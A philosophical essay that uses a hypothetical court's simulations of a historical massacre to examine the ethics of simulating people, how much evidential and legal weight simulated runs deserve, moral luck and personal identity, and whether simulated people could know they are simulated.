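Creating people in order to use them is a third possible wrong. According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, we must treat a person as an end and not only as a means. The villagers exist because a court needed evidence. Creating them for that reason may not wrong them by itself, since parents have had children to help on the farm or inherit a throne and still loved them. But the court wrongs the villagers if it gives their interests no weight once they exist.

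An experimenter who works with ordinary people can ask for their consent and let them leave. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that simply applying current human norms to digital minds wouldn't always be appropriate, and consent is an example. Nobody can ask a simulated villager for permission before she exists. Someone could ask her on the first morning of the run, but she would then know she was in a simulation and would stop behaving as the original villager did.

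For the same reason, the court has to deceive everyone, which is the fourth wrong. For example, a villager saves for her daughter's wedding, but the simulation will end before the wedding takes place. She can't know this if she is to act like the original villager, so a faithful simulation requires deceiving her.

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2017) mentions the view that an emulated life has no value if the person is badly deceived about their situation, however rich the life seems to them. Kent suggests that one answer is to emulate a whole community, whose members really do interact. In the court's full runs, the villager's daughter is as real as the villager. If the court tried to reduce the suffering by simulating only the official and filling his house with unconscious figures, he would be even more deceived, because the wife he loved would feel nothing.

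### Whether repeated suffering adds up

So far, the deaths in each run have been counted as additional deaths. That is open to question, especially for a simulation of the past. The real villagers have already been through the real massacre, so someone might think that a run which reproduced their experiences exactly would add no suffering to the world.

Suppose two brains are in exactly the same conscious state. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the view that there are two experiences *Duplication*, and the view that there is only one *Unification*. If Unification is true, the court could offer the strange excuse that a perfectly faithful run hurt nobody, because the originals had already had every experience in it. Only inaccurate runs would create new suffering.

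Bostrom rejects Unification, partly because it would mean that copying a brain in agony does no harm. He also points out that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody could cause any pain.

Counting identical experiences only once would also undermine what we learn from experience. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, far more observers will measure 2.7 than will measure 3.1 by mistake, so a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. But under this way of counting, both readings would be equally common in an infinite universe. Your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

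The only explicit defence of Unification Bostrom could find was by Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap their parts, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you were one of these brains, no single step would move you, yet you would finish at the other end. Zuboff seems to conclude that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that the story may raise a puzzle about personal identity, but there are two brains on the table throughout, and each can have its own experience.

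Kent has more sympathy for the idea that repetition adds little. Suppose we can give a dying woman, Alice, the same good emulated life many times, or give many dying people one such life each. *Replication futility* is the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value. *Replication inferiority* is the weaker view that it adds less than giving lives to different people. Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people.

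But Kent is writing about good lives, and his reasons don't transfer easily to suffering. He says a varied universe seems more interesting, and that it seems unjust to give Alice all the lives and everyone else none. A second identical massacre adds no variety, but it is no less terrible than the first. And if justice matters here, it seems to count against making one villager die 630 times.

The court's runs start from different points, so they won't usually be identical. Kent argues that if an exact repetition of a life has no value, a repetition in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly a different shade can have very little. Suppose that in 400 runs the same villager hides in the same barn and dies with nearly the same thoughts. If Kent's reasoning also holds for suffering, someone who thinks exact repetition adds nothing should think the villager's 400 deaths are not much worse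 than one. They would then need a way to measure how similar two lives are. Kent is wary of such measures, because people could use them to argue that some groups of ordinary human beings count for less.

Without a gradual discount of this kind, counting identical runs as one leads to absurd results. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, consider 100 identical simulations that begin to differ, perhaps by a single atom. If identical runs count as one, a change that no one inside could notice would turn one person into many. They can't find a non-arbitrary point at which a difference becomes big enough for runs to count separately, so they count even identical runs separately.

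That view has a problem with computers that perform every operation twice, which engineers sometimes build to correct hardware errors. Neal asks whether such a computer, running one conscious program, creates one conscious being or two. Schneider and Olum had raised the same difficulty, noting that Tandem Computers built such machines, and asked why an engineer's design should matter to a philosopher. If the answer is one, Neal asks whether two runs would still be one being if a few colours differed almost imperceptibly between them. He also wonders whether any of this matters. It could matter to the court, because if the answer is two, using such a computer would double its 126,000 deaths.

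Bostrom argues that whether doubling a computer's circuitry doubles the experience depends on how the engineers do it. If they double each logic gate and rejoin the outputs before the next one, there is still only one experience, because a single gate is far too simple to have an experience of its own. If they build two complete circuits that work independently, there are two experiences. Between these extremes, the experience exists twice if each separate stretch of circuitry is extensive enough to produce it alone.

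He imagines splitting a working computer down the middle to find the moment at which one experience becomes two. Someone draws an imaginary plane along every wire, placed so that no current crosses it, then slides a thin sheet of insulation into the plane and pulls the halves apart. Drawing the plane changes nothing, and pulling the halves apart only moves two circuits that are already independent, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. But since no current was crossing the plane, the insulation changes only what would have happened if part of one half had failed. Anyone who doubts, with Maudlin, that a rusting chain could end a toothache should find it just as odd that a sheet of insulation could start a second one.

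Bostrom also considers insulation that sometimes lets signals through, and computers whose unreliable parts happen to get everything right. He finds no sharp point at which an experience appears or doubles, so he suggests that there can be a fractional quantity of it. A computer might produce 0.85 of a pain that feels exactly like a whole one. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less when one person has it instead of two. A court that ran its simulations on unreliable hardware could then record 200 deaths as 170. Bostrom acknowledges that someone could instead say it is indeterminate whether the computer is running the program at all.

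His suggestion also weakens the neuron-replacement argument for conscious computers. If the villager's experience shrank in quantity as the surgeons installed the chips, the red cloth would never look pale to her, and she would never be wrong about its colour.

Bostrom's case against Unification seems strong, and Unification wouldn't help the court much anyway, because the court's simulations differ from one another and from the real past. The court can at least avoid exact repetitions, which would teach it nothing new.

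### Safeguards and what they cost

The safest course would be to check each program before running it. A *nonperson predicate* is a test that certifies some programs as definitely not people and returns "don't know" for the rest. It can fail to recognise any number of harmless programs, but it must never certify a person as a nonperson. Yudkowsky, who proposed the idea, says that in principle this takes less than a full theory of consciousness, because we would only have to recognise some of the cases where consciousness is absent. In practice, he suspects that nobody can resolve only half of the confusion about consciousness. He says he has no better test than one that always returns "don't know", which meets the definition but is useless.

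Arbital explains why a useful test is so hard to build. Someone would have to know at least one thing that consciousness definitely requires, which is what functionalists and their critics disagree about. The test also can't approve broad classes of program. Even a model of gravity could be unsafe, because an enormous system of moving bodies could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. If the test blocks the obvious ways of modelling people, the best model left may still be a person, in a form the test doesn't recognize. One commenter adds that the test mustn't involve running the program and asking it whether it is conscious, because someone may already have suffered by then.

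Another commenter is more optimistic, arguing that an AI with even a primitive understanding of what its makers would object to could avoid the worst offences and ask them about doubtful cases. The court might do something similar for the weather, the crops and a crude model of distant towns, but the official would still be a problem. If, as Neal argues, the court can be nearly certain about his hardest choice only by computing his thoughts, then no trustworthy test could certify the program that computes them unless somebody first showed that functionalism was false.

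Cruder models would be less accurate, and they might still be people. According to Arbital, a program can almost certainly be a person without modelling individual neurons. A slightly simplified villager could differ too much from the original to be good evidence but still feel pain when shot.

Stopping early is more promising. If the court halts each run as soon as the official gives the order, it still gets its result of 630 out of 1,000, and the soldiers never shoot the 126,000 people who would have died. But the court then switches those people off too, which raises the number switched off from 874,000 to a million unless the court saves them.

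The court also loses some evidence. It won't see whether the official tried to withdraw the order an hour later. And many of the traces that help it choose between possible pasts, such as the graves and the orphans' memories, come from after the killing. The court can check a run against the graves in full detail only if the run continues until someone digs them.

When the soldiers raise their rifles, the program could stop computing the villagers' brains and replace the villagers with unconscious figures that scream and fall convincingly. This is much easier than using such figures all year, because each has to pass for a particular villager for only a few seconds. But unless the court saves the villager, the swap still ends her conscious life, although painlessly. It also spoils the run if she would have said something that made a soldier refuse to fire. The court could build a figure able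 to plead as she would have, but anyone who bases moral status on agency might then count the figure as a victim too.

Compensation is the one safeguard that doesn't reduce the simulation's accuracy, because it begins after the court has its answer. The court could restart everyone in a peaceful district, including the people the soldiers shot, tell them the truth, and let them live out their lives. Simulating a million brains for forty more years would take about 10³² operations at Bostrom's highest figure for the brain. The planetary computer could do that in about a ten-billionth of a second, not counting the surroundings, so a court that owned one could hardly claim that it lacked the computing power to keep people alive.

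But compensation doesn't undo the harm. A man who tortures a stranger and then pays for her retirement has still tortured her. If the court restarts a villager from a copy it made before the shooting, she won't remember the pain, but somebody felt it. If it keeps her memories, she has to live with having been killed and with knowing that the court arranged it to settle a question about someone else.

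The court would do the least harm by stopping each run at the order, saving everyone, and letting them live on. Even so, it would have created a million people without their consent and deceived them for up to a year. They would include 630 versions of the official who remember giving an order the original may never have given.

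## What a verdict from a simulation would be worth

The court runs 1,000 simulations, and the official gives the order in 630 of them. The prosecutor tells the judges that there is a 63 percent chance the official is guilty. That is true only if the runs deserve equal weight and the simulated official decides as the real one would have.

### From runs to a probability of guilt

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells the court how to count its runs:

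P(guilty | evidence) = Σ wᵢgᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here gᵢ is 1 if the official gives the order in run i and 0 if he doesn't, and wᵢ is the run's weight. The court finds the weight by multiplying the probability of the run's starting point, as judged before anyone looked at the evidence, by the probability of the surviving evidence if history had gone as it does in that run. If the court drew its starting points at random in proportion to the first probability, it needs only the second.

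If all the weights are equal, the formula gives a probability of guilt of 630/1,000, or 63 percent. But suppose a cheerful letter survives, which the official wrote to his sister the day after the massacre. He might have written it whether or not he gave the order, so the letter doesn't rule out any run. Suppose the probability of his writing it is 0.1 if he gave the order and 0.3 if he didn't. The guilty runs then have a total weight of 630 × 0.1 = 63, and the innocent ones 370 × 0.3 = 111. His probability of guilt is now 63/174, or about 36 percent.

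The court could get the same answer by keeping only the runs in which he writes the letter, since more of the guilty runs would drop out. But it would have to discard about 826 simulated districts, when estimating two probabilities would be enough.

### Why more runs don't correct a biased model

Weighting the runs properly doesn't help if the model of the official is wrong. Suppose his superiors want the massacre, and he might give in at any of 100 moments during the day. If the simulated official has a 1 percent chance of giving in each time, he gives the order with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the real man's chance was only half a percent each time, the correct figure is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

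An error of half a percentage point in the model has raised the probability that the person is the murderer from 39.4 percent to 63.4 percent. Running more simulations would make the wrong figure look more reliable, because it reduces only the margin of error from chance. That margin is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 runs and about a tenth of a point with a million, so after a million runs the court would report 63.4 percent with great confidence.

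Independent witnesses make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. The runs all use the same model, so they share its mistakes, and comparing them won't reveal those mistakes. The bias could easily come from how the engineers fill gaps in the official's character. If they use what they know about other officials, they will rely on the well-documented ones, some of whom may be well documented because they stood trial for massacres.

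The engineers could test the machine on officials whose guilt or innocence the documents already establish, as long as they keep those documents out of the simulation. Suppose it produces a figure near 63 percent for 15 in every 100 guilty officials and 10 in every 100 innocent ones. Such a figure is then 1.5 times as likely if the man is guilty as if he is innocent. If one in ten officials in his position gave such an order, the odds that he is guilty rise from 1:9 to 1.5:9, so the probability is about 14 percent, not 63. Even 14 may be too high or too low, because the machine might be less accurate for a man who left few records than for the men who left enough for a test.

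### Whether a correct probability would be enough

A criminal court shouldn't convict anyone at 63 percent anyway, but in many civil cases a claimant only has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a puzzle about this in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, about whom they know nothing else, because he probably climbed the fence. They could make the same case against each of the 499 who paid. Most people think the spectator should win, even though the probability is slightly against him.

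The verdict on the official has a similar weakness. Suppose he refused, somebody else gave the order, and the same graves and papers survived. The court would still have run the same simulations and reached the same 63 percent. But a reasonably good eyewitness would probably have testified differently if he had refused.

The simulation can still help the court understand evidence it already has. For example, the court might learn only by simulating the district that a refusal would usually have led to an angry letter from the capital. The absence of such a letter would then count against him. But if the traces would be the same whether he was guilty or innocent, no amount of computing can show which he was.

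### The likeness of a dead man in an Arizona court

Judges may find a film harder to doubt than a probability. If the court plays them a recording of run 212, they will watch a man with the official's face and voice give the order, although he refuses in 370 other recordings they have not seen.

Judges in Arizona recently had to consider how much a likeness of a dead man can influence a court, though the technology was far simpler than a simulation of the past. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021. At the sentencing hearing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of her brother forgave his killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), the judge said "I loved that AI" and called the forgiveness genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten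 and a half years, more than prosecutors had asked for.

The video was a scripted likeness of Pelkey, and nobody had simulated his mind. Wales told Gault that she wrote the words herself (*Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, 2026).

On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the manslaughter conviction but threw out the sentence. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* that the judges had no objection to the real footage of Pelkey in the video. They found the synthetic part unreliable because it presented his sister's imagined statements as his own. The state had argued that the words reflected what his sister believed he would have said, that the two were close, and that the message fitted something he had written. The judges replied that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between a family's belief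 and the victim's own voice.

The likeness said at the start that AI had recreated it, but it also described the video as a true representation of Pelkey, and the judges held that no disclaimer could cure that. They couldn't tell exactly how the video had affected the sentence, but they were sure that it had played a part and that relying on it had made the hearing fundamentally unfair.

Wales told Gault that she is ready to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. If she does, everyone will hear them as a sister's opinion of her brother. The recording of run 212 is likewise the engineers' opinion of the official. If they could show that their model decides as he did, they could answer the charge of unreliability better than Wales can, but they can't show that with the recording alone.

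### Blaming people for what they would have done

Now suppose the model is perfect, and a newly found diary proves that the real official gave the order. The court wants to know how much of his guilt was bad luck. Another man almost got the official's post, but he caught a fever before the interview and spent his life teaching school in the capital. The court runs 1,000 counterfactual simulations in which it cures the fever. The schoolteacher becomes the official, and in 900 of the runs he orders the massacre.

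In 1976 Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel each published a paper called *Moral Luck* on this kind of problem. Nagel starts from the idea that we can't fairly judge people for things outside their control. Yet we judge a drunk driver who kills a child far more harshly than one who swerves across an empty pavement. We also judge people for how they respond to situations they didn't choose. Nagel's example is an officer in a concentration camp who might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man, who led a harmless life in Argentina, might have become such an officer if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930.

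If luck shouldn't affect blame, the schoolteacher is nearly as bad as the official, and the counterfactual runs have shown it. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman accepts something close to this. He argues that a person who would freely have done a terrible thing can be as blameworthy as the person who did it, although the first is not to blame for any deed.

But it is unclear which of the lives a person could have lived should count. With a fast enough computer, the court could simulate every villager in a million sets of circumstances, and for each villager it would probably find a set in which they do something dreadful. It could also find circumstances in which the official hides fugitives in his cellar. Taking luck away doesn't leave one true set of circumstances in which to judge someone, because everyone's circumstances are partly luck.

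The runs also change the man they are supposed to test. By the time the schoolteacher gives the order, he has spent a year among soldiers, flatterers and superiors who frighten him. The real schoolteacher never became that person or made that decision.

Williams gives another reason to treat actual deeds differently. He describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to console the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A person's actual deeds belong to their life in a way that hypothetical deeds don't. If someone shows the schoolteacher the recordings, he might reasonably be horrified and resolve never to accept a position of power, but he has no victims to apologise to.

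Counterfactual runs seem more useful for excusing people than for accusing them. Courts already ask hypothetical questions when a defendant claims to have acted under threat. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* excuses some people who gave in to threats of force that a person of reasonable firmness couldn't have resisted. If 900 out of 1,000 ordinary people give the order under the official's circumstances, his lawyers have a better argument for mercy. It's still debatable whether that argument should succeed, because 100 people refused and many of us think that nobody should kill 200 people to save himself.

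### What God was supposed to know

Long before computer simulation, theologians argued about whether people could be judged for what they would have done. In the fifth century, some Christians in Gaul suggested that God judges children who die in infancy by the lives they would have led. Augustine objected that nobody deserves punishment for sins they never committed. He also pointed out that scripture describes a man whom God took early to spare him from sin, which would have been useless if the sins he would have committed still counted against him.

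The Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina gave the fullest account of how God could know such things, in a book published in 1588. He held that God knows what every possible creature would freely do in every possible situation. He called this *middle knowledge*, because he placed it between God's knowledge of everything that is possible and God's knowledge of what will actually happen. On this view, God plans history without forcing anyone, by choosing which people to create and which situations to put them in.

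A story in the First Book of Samuel became a standard example. David is hiding in the town of Keilah and asks God whether the townspeople would hand him over to King Saul. God answers that they would, and David leaves before they can.

The standard objection is that nothing seems to make the answer true. The townspeople never handed David over, so their actions can't make it true. Their characters can't either, because Molina believed that a free person's character and circumstances don't determine what they do. The philosopher Robert Adams revived this objection in 1977, arguing that the townspeople's character and intentions could make a betrayal probable but not certain, since people who are free in Molina's sense can act out of character. Alvin Plantinga, who defended a view like Molina's, replied that we can be more confident that some claims of this kind are true than that every truth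 needs something to make it true.

The objection's effect on the court depends on whether people's choices are determined. If the schoolteacher's brain and surroundings determine what he does, they also determine what he would have done, and a good enough machine could calculate it. If they don't, the court might find that he gives the order in 900 runs out of 1,000, and there may be nothing more to discover. It would then be condemning him for a strong tendency. Molina thought God knew what each person would freely choose, but not by calculating it from their character, so a better simulation wouldn't give the court the same knowledge.

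### Whether punishing a copy punishes the culprit

The diary proves the original official guilty, but he has been dead for 200 years. Someone proposes that the court punish a simulated official in his place.

In 370 of the court's runs, the simulated official refused to give the order, and it would be perverse to punish him for a massacre when he faced the same choice and chose better. In the other 630 he gave it, and perhaps he should answer for the simulated villagers who died. But the 200 people killed in the real massacre died long before anyone started the simulation. He could be guilty of killing them only if he is the same person as the man who ordered it.

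John Locke called "person" a forensic term because it concerns reward and punishment, and he thought that we remain the same person as far back as our consciousness of our past extends. Suppose someone had scanned the original's brain on his deathbed, and the court now runs the scan. The man who wakes up remembers giving the real order and may even be proud of it. If he is conscious, many people would feel that the court had caught the culprit.

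In the 1950s Williams invented a case that counts against this. A man called Charles wakes up with what seem to be the memories and character of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. The same thing could happen to Charles's brother Robert. They can't both be Fawkes, because then they would be one person rather than two. Williams concluded that we shouldn't say Charles is Fawkes even if this happens only to him.

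The same reasoning applies to scans. If the court runs the deathbed scan on 630 separate computers, at most one of the men who wake up can be the official, and nothing distinguishes him from the others. The philosopher Derek Parfit instead concluded from cases like this that identity matters less than we suppose. He thought that what matters is the psychological connection between an earlier person and a later one, and one person can have that connection to several later people. On that view, guilt might pass to every copy. The court could then sentence each copy to ten years, for a total of 6,300 years of punishment for one crime, which seems a good reason to doubt that guilt can multiply so easily.

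The court's actual prisoner has an even weaker connection to the original. The engineers built the simulated official from surviving records and guesses, without a scan of the original's brain. He seems to remember a promise to his mother, but the memory comes from an engineer's decision, not from a promise. Remembering an event, rather than being right about it by accident, requires a memory that comes from the event in the right way. So even if he happens to resemble the original in every detail, he looks more like an innocent stranger with a murderer's memories than the murderer.

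### Whether simulated people are responsible for anything

The verdict could still apply to what the simulated official did inside his own run. But he might plead that the court chose his temper, his memories and the morning on which he woke up, and then let the consequences follow.

Philosophers have argued about a similar plea for decades. In a series of cases by Derk Pereboom, a man called Plum kills someone. In the first case, scientists control Plum's brain directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him rigorously, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between the cases could make him responsible in the last. His opponents, who think that ordinary people can be responsible even if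 their actions are determined, sometimes start from the claim that Plum is responsible in the fourth case and conclude that he is responsible in the first too.

Wen (2025), in *Simulation & Manipulation*, uses simulations to support these opponents. A manipulator sets up a person's situation, and a simulator sets a program's starting values. The laws of nature or the program's rules then take over, and the person acts through their own reasoning and desires. Wen argues that the two cases are alike in everything that bears on responsibility, so if one excuses people, the other does too. But simulated people probably are responsible for what they do, and if so, manipulation doesn't remove responsibility either.

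Wen gives two reasons for thinking that simulated people are responsible. One is that the simulators want the people inside to do things, and so have an interest in giving them meaningful lives. For example, a scientist will work harder on a cure for cancer if the achievement will really be hers. This is unconvincing, because she would work just as hard if she only believed it would be hers. The simulators need her to feel responsible, which she could do without being responsible.

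The other, better reason is that a simulation can contain everything we normally need to hold someone responsible: an agent, an action, and a community whose members can resent or appreciate what the agent did. Wen suggests that in a simulation of the twentieth century, Mother Teresa could resent Hitler. The villagers who survive the court's massacres could certainly resent the official. Wen claims only that these conditions make responsibility very likely, not that they guarantee it.

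Pereboom has a strong reply, which is that Plum meets the same conditions. He is an agent, he kills White, and White's friends resent him for it. Anyone who still thinks that the scientists' control excuses Plum must already believe that responsibility requires something more, and will say the same about the official. Wen fairly answers that this extra requirement amounts to a ban on manipulation, which is the point in dispute. But conditions that manipulated people already satisfy can't show that manipulation leaves responsibility intact. Wen has shown that if either the simulated official or Plum is responsible, the other probably is too, but hasn't shown that either of them is.

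Other philosophers think it matters whether the manipulator was aiming at a particular deed. The scientists wanted White dead, whereas the court only wanted to know what would happen. Wen allows that this might be right, though it wouldn't persuade people who think manipulation and ordinary determinism are alike. But suppose a prosecutor keeps trying starting points until he finds one that leads to the order, and it happens to match one the court had chosen at random. The two simulated officials have the same thoughts and give the same order to the same soldiers. It would be strange if what somebody outside the simulation wanted meant that only one of them was guilty.

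Even if the simulated official is responsible, the court is in a poor position to punish him, because it set up the situation and let the massacre happen to get the evidence. When police officers arrange a robbery to see who will join in, many people think they have lost the right to punish whoever does. The court has gone further than those officers, since it also created the person who committed the crime.

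## Why a person in a faithful simulation could not tell

The simulated official and villagers do not know that a court created them, although one of the villagers might wonder. Suppose that 200 years ago, a midwife in the real district lay awake one night wondering whether her whole world was an imitation made by judges who wanted to watch her neighbours. In a faithful simulation, the simulated midwife lies awake on the same night with the same worry. Only the simulated midwife's worry is true, but neither woman can find out which one she is.

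### Why every test gives the same result

The argument needs only the definition of a faithful simulation:

1. The simulated midwife thinks and does whatever the original thought and did.
2. If the simulated midwife concludes that she is simulated, the original concluded it too, and was mistaken.
3. If the simulated midwife concludes that she is real, so did the original, and this time the simulated midwife is mistaken.
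4. So no way of making up her mind gives the right answer in both cases.

Experiments would not help the simulated midwife find out. Suppose she drops a stone a hundred times and measures each fall by her pulse, to check whether careless simulators have made stones fall unevenly. She does this only because the original midwife did, and she must count the same number of beats, or she would have a thought that the original never had. The original was just as likely to get whatever result she gets.

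Let S mean that she is simulated, O that she is the original, and E whatever she observes. Bayes' rule gives:

P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | O) P(O)]

The *likelihood ratio*, P(E | S) divided by P(E | O), measures how strongly the observation favours one answer over the other. Here it is 1, so the observation favours neither. If she starts out 20 percent confident that she is simulated, and the observation had a probability of 0.7 either way, her updated confidence is 0.14/0.70, which is still 20 percent. The right starting confidence is a separate question that depends partly on how many simulations there are.

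Neal makes the same assumption about a participant in Newcomb's problem who knows that the Predictor simulates people. If she starts with a probability of one half that she is the simulated participant, and nothing she knows bears on whether she is, her probability should still be one half after she chooses, whichever boxes she takes.

Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation good enough that the people in it can't tell, but that predicts them correctly only 70 percent of the time. The court's runs suggest that this could easily happen. Many of them are wrong about the official, but no version of him could notice, because none can compare his life with the original's. If the midwife eats porridge on a morning when the original ate bread, the porridge is no evidence to her that she is simulated. A difference would be evidence only if it were of a kind more common in simulations than in ordinary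 life.

### Glitches and cover-ups

Careless simulators might produce such differences. A stone might hang in the air for a moment, or a neighbour might repeat the same sentence all afternoon. According to *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (2018), the philosopher Ned Markosian has argued that all our evidence favours a real external world, and that a major glitch would be evidence against it.

Finding no glitches is evidence only against simulations that would probably contain them. Suppose the midwife thinks it 80 percent likely that she is the original, 10 percent likely that she is in a faithful simulation, and 10 percent likely that she is in a careless one, which a thorough search would always expose. She searches and finds nothing. This rules out the careless simulation and lowers her probability of being simulated from 20 percent to 10/90, or about 11 percent. More searching won't lower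 it further, because she would find nothing in a faithful simulation either.

Even careless simulators could cover up their mistakes. Bostrom suggests that they might edit the brain of anyone who noticed one, which would leave the midwife with no memory of the hanging stone. If they can do that, she can't fully trust her reasoning either. Chalmers concedes that this kind of doubt is particularly hard to defeat, but he considers it a separate problem. The doubt can arise without a computer simulation, as it did when Descartes imagined a demon that could make him go wrong even in adding two and three.

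### Whether being conscious settles the matter

If simulated people feel nothing, the midwife seems to have an easy way to tell that she is not simulated. Neal mentions in a footnote that if a detailed simulation of you would be a zombie, you know you are not the simulation, because you know you are not a zombie.

But the zombie would say this too. It would notice what it called the ache in its back and conclude that it was real.

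But the original is relying on her ache, which the zombie doesn't have, rather than on what she says. If there is nothing it is like to be the zombie, the argument can't mislead it, and the zombie isn't really a candidate when she asks which of the two she might be. This reply is persuasive, but it has an awkward consequence. The same brain activity makes both midwives believe they are conscious, so the original would have believed it even if she had felt nothing. Anyone who thinks we know our experiences directly can accept that, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks introspection is a brain process that can go wrong like any other.

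In either case, knowing that she is conscious isn't enough to show her that she isn't simulated. She also has to know that simulated people are not conscious, and she can't learn that from an ache in her back. Suppose someone today, leaving their own consciousness aside, thinks it 20 percent likely that they are simulated. If they give simulated people a 10 percent chance of being conscious, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and noticing that they are conscious should lower the 20 percent to about 2.4 percent. If they use 88 percent, the median answer about brain simulations in Caviola and Saad's survey, it should fall only to about 18 percent.

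### Whether the original has better evidence

The argument so far has assumed that two people have the same evidence if they think alike and everything seems the same to them. *Externalists* about evidence deny this. They hold that a person's evidence can include the things she sees, as well as how things seem to her. On this view, when the original midwife looked at her hand, the hand itself was part of her evidence. The simulated midwife has only a simulated hand, so her evidence is different, even though she would describe it in the same words.

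Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) uses this view against Bostrom. He cites Timothy Williamson's argument that people don't always know what their evidence is, which would explain how the simulated midwife could have different evidence without noticing. He also describes a version based on W. V. Quine, who took our evidence to be the stimulation of our sense organs. On this version, simulated people can't have the evidence that light is striking their eyes in a certain way, because they have no eyes.

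If externalists are right, the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. No simulated person could have the evidence "I see my hand", so P(E | S) is zero, and the original's evidence proves that she is real. Weatherson concludes, more cautiously, that someone can be very confident that she is human without breaking any rule of reasoning, even if she knows that most people like her are simulated.

Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, tests the idea on simpler cases. Suppose a reliable authority tells you that half the people in the world, chosen at random, have just received a drug without noticing and are hallucinating normal surroundings. You are one of the people seeing normally, and you see a cat. Chalmers thinks you should obviously be only 50 percent confident that the cat is there, though an externalist might say that the cat is part of your evidence, so you can be very confident. Similarly,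 if you know that nine out of ten zebras in zoos are perfect holograms, you should be 90 percent confident that you are looking at a hologram, even if you are looking at a real zebra. He then replaces the zoos with countries, and the countries with whole worlds in which every apparent table is simulated.

Most externalists can accept these verdicts, because they already allow other information to override what a person sees. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio holds that the visitor might still know that she is seeing a zebra, but even she thinks it would be unreasonable for the visitor to go on believing it.

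Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Bostrom's Response to My Discussion of the Simulation Argument*, published Bostrom's warning that people who bet against the odds would soon lose their children's college funds. A commenter gave the standard externalist answer: if everyone who claims to be Napoleon bets on it, all but one will go broke, but an externalist can still advise the real Napoleon differently from the others.

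The advice is correct, but nobody can follow it. Suppose the court runs 1,000 faithful simulations of the midwife. She and her 1,000 simulated copies all end up equally confident that they are real, because a faithful simulation reproduces everything she thinks, including her confidence. The original may have evidence that the copies lack, but it can't make her more confident than they are.

Ofra Magidor has argued that externalists should also accept that someone in a sceptical scenario can know she is in one, although *This is the bad case* questions whether her argument should persuade them. If Magidor is right, a simulated midwife might know that she was simulated. But she would have to believe it, and if the simulation is faithful, the original midwife must have believed that she was simulated too.

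Thomas (2021) considers a subtler externalist argument in *Simulation Expectation*. We seem to know that the universe is billions of years old, enormous and mostly lifeless. Simulators would have little reason to create such a universe when they could just simulate its appearance. So if our evidence includes the fact that the universe really is this way, and not just that it looks this way, that evidence counts against our being simulated. Thomas tentatively replies that if the general appearance of our world makes it much more likely that we are simulated, it also makes it unlikely that the universe really is this way, which could prevent us from knowing that it is.

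Thomas and Chalmers both need some independent reason to take the possibility seriously. Chalmers's cases begin with a report that hallucinations or holograms are common, and he says that the simulation argument gives us a similar reason for doubt. The midwife had no such report, only an odd thought one night. A visitor to an ordinary zoo can know that she is looking at a zebra without first ruling out holograms. In the same way, the original midwife may have known that she was real, even though the simulated midwife would say the same of herself with equal confidence.

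### Physical tests

Some physicists have proposed looking for signs that a computer is running our universe, using much better instruments than the midwife's stones and pulse.

In 2012 Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage asked what we would see if simulators computed our universe on a cubic grid of points, as physicists do when they simulate the particles inside atomic nuclei. A grid limits how much energy a particle can carry and makes directions along the grid slightly different from diagonal ones. The most energetic cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, might therefore arrive in a pattern that reflected the grid. The three physicists calculated from the cosmic-ray energies already observed that the points of any such grid could be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart.

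Finding such a pattern would not prove that we live in a simulation, because space could have a grid-like structure without anybody computing it. Not finding one would rule out only grids of certain kinds and sizes. Bostrom doubts that there would be a grid to find. He says on his website, *The Simulation Argument*, that even the earliest simulations containing observers would probably save computation by working mostly at a much higher level than particles.

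In 2017, Tom Campbell and colleagues proposed looking for shortcuts that simulators might take. They suggested that a simulation run with limited computing power might, like a video game, fill in details only when they become available to a person, not when a machine detects them. Particles that pass through two slits build up a striped pattern, but the stripes disappear if something records which slit each particle went through. If a machine makes the record and somebody destroys it before anyone looks, standard quantum mechanics still predicts no stripes, because the machine has already recorded the paths. Seeing stripes in that experiment would therefore support Campbell's idea.

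Stripes would also mean that standard quantum mechanics was wrong, and physicists would have other explanations to consider, including the older idea that consciousness plays a part in quantum measurement. If there were no stripes, we would learn only that nobody is saving computation in this particular way.

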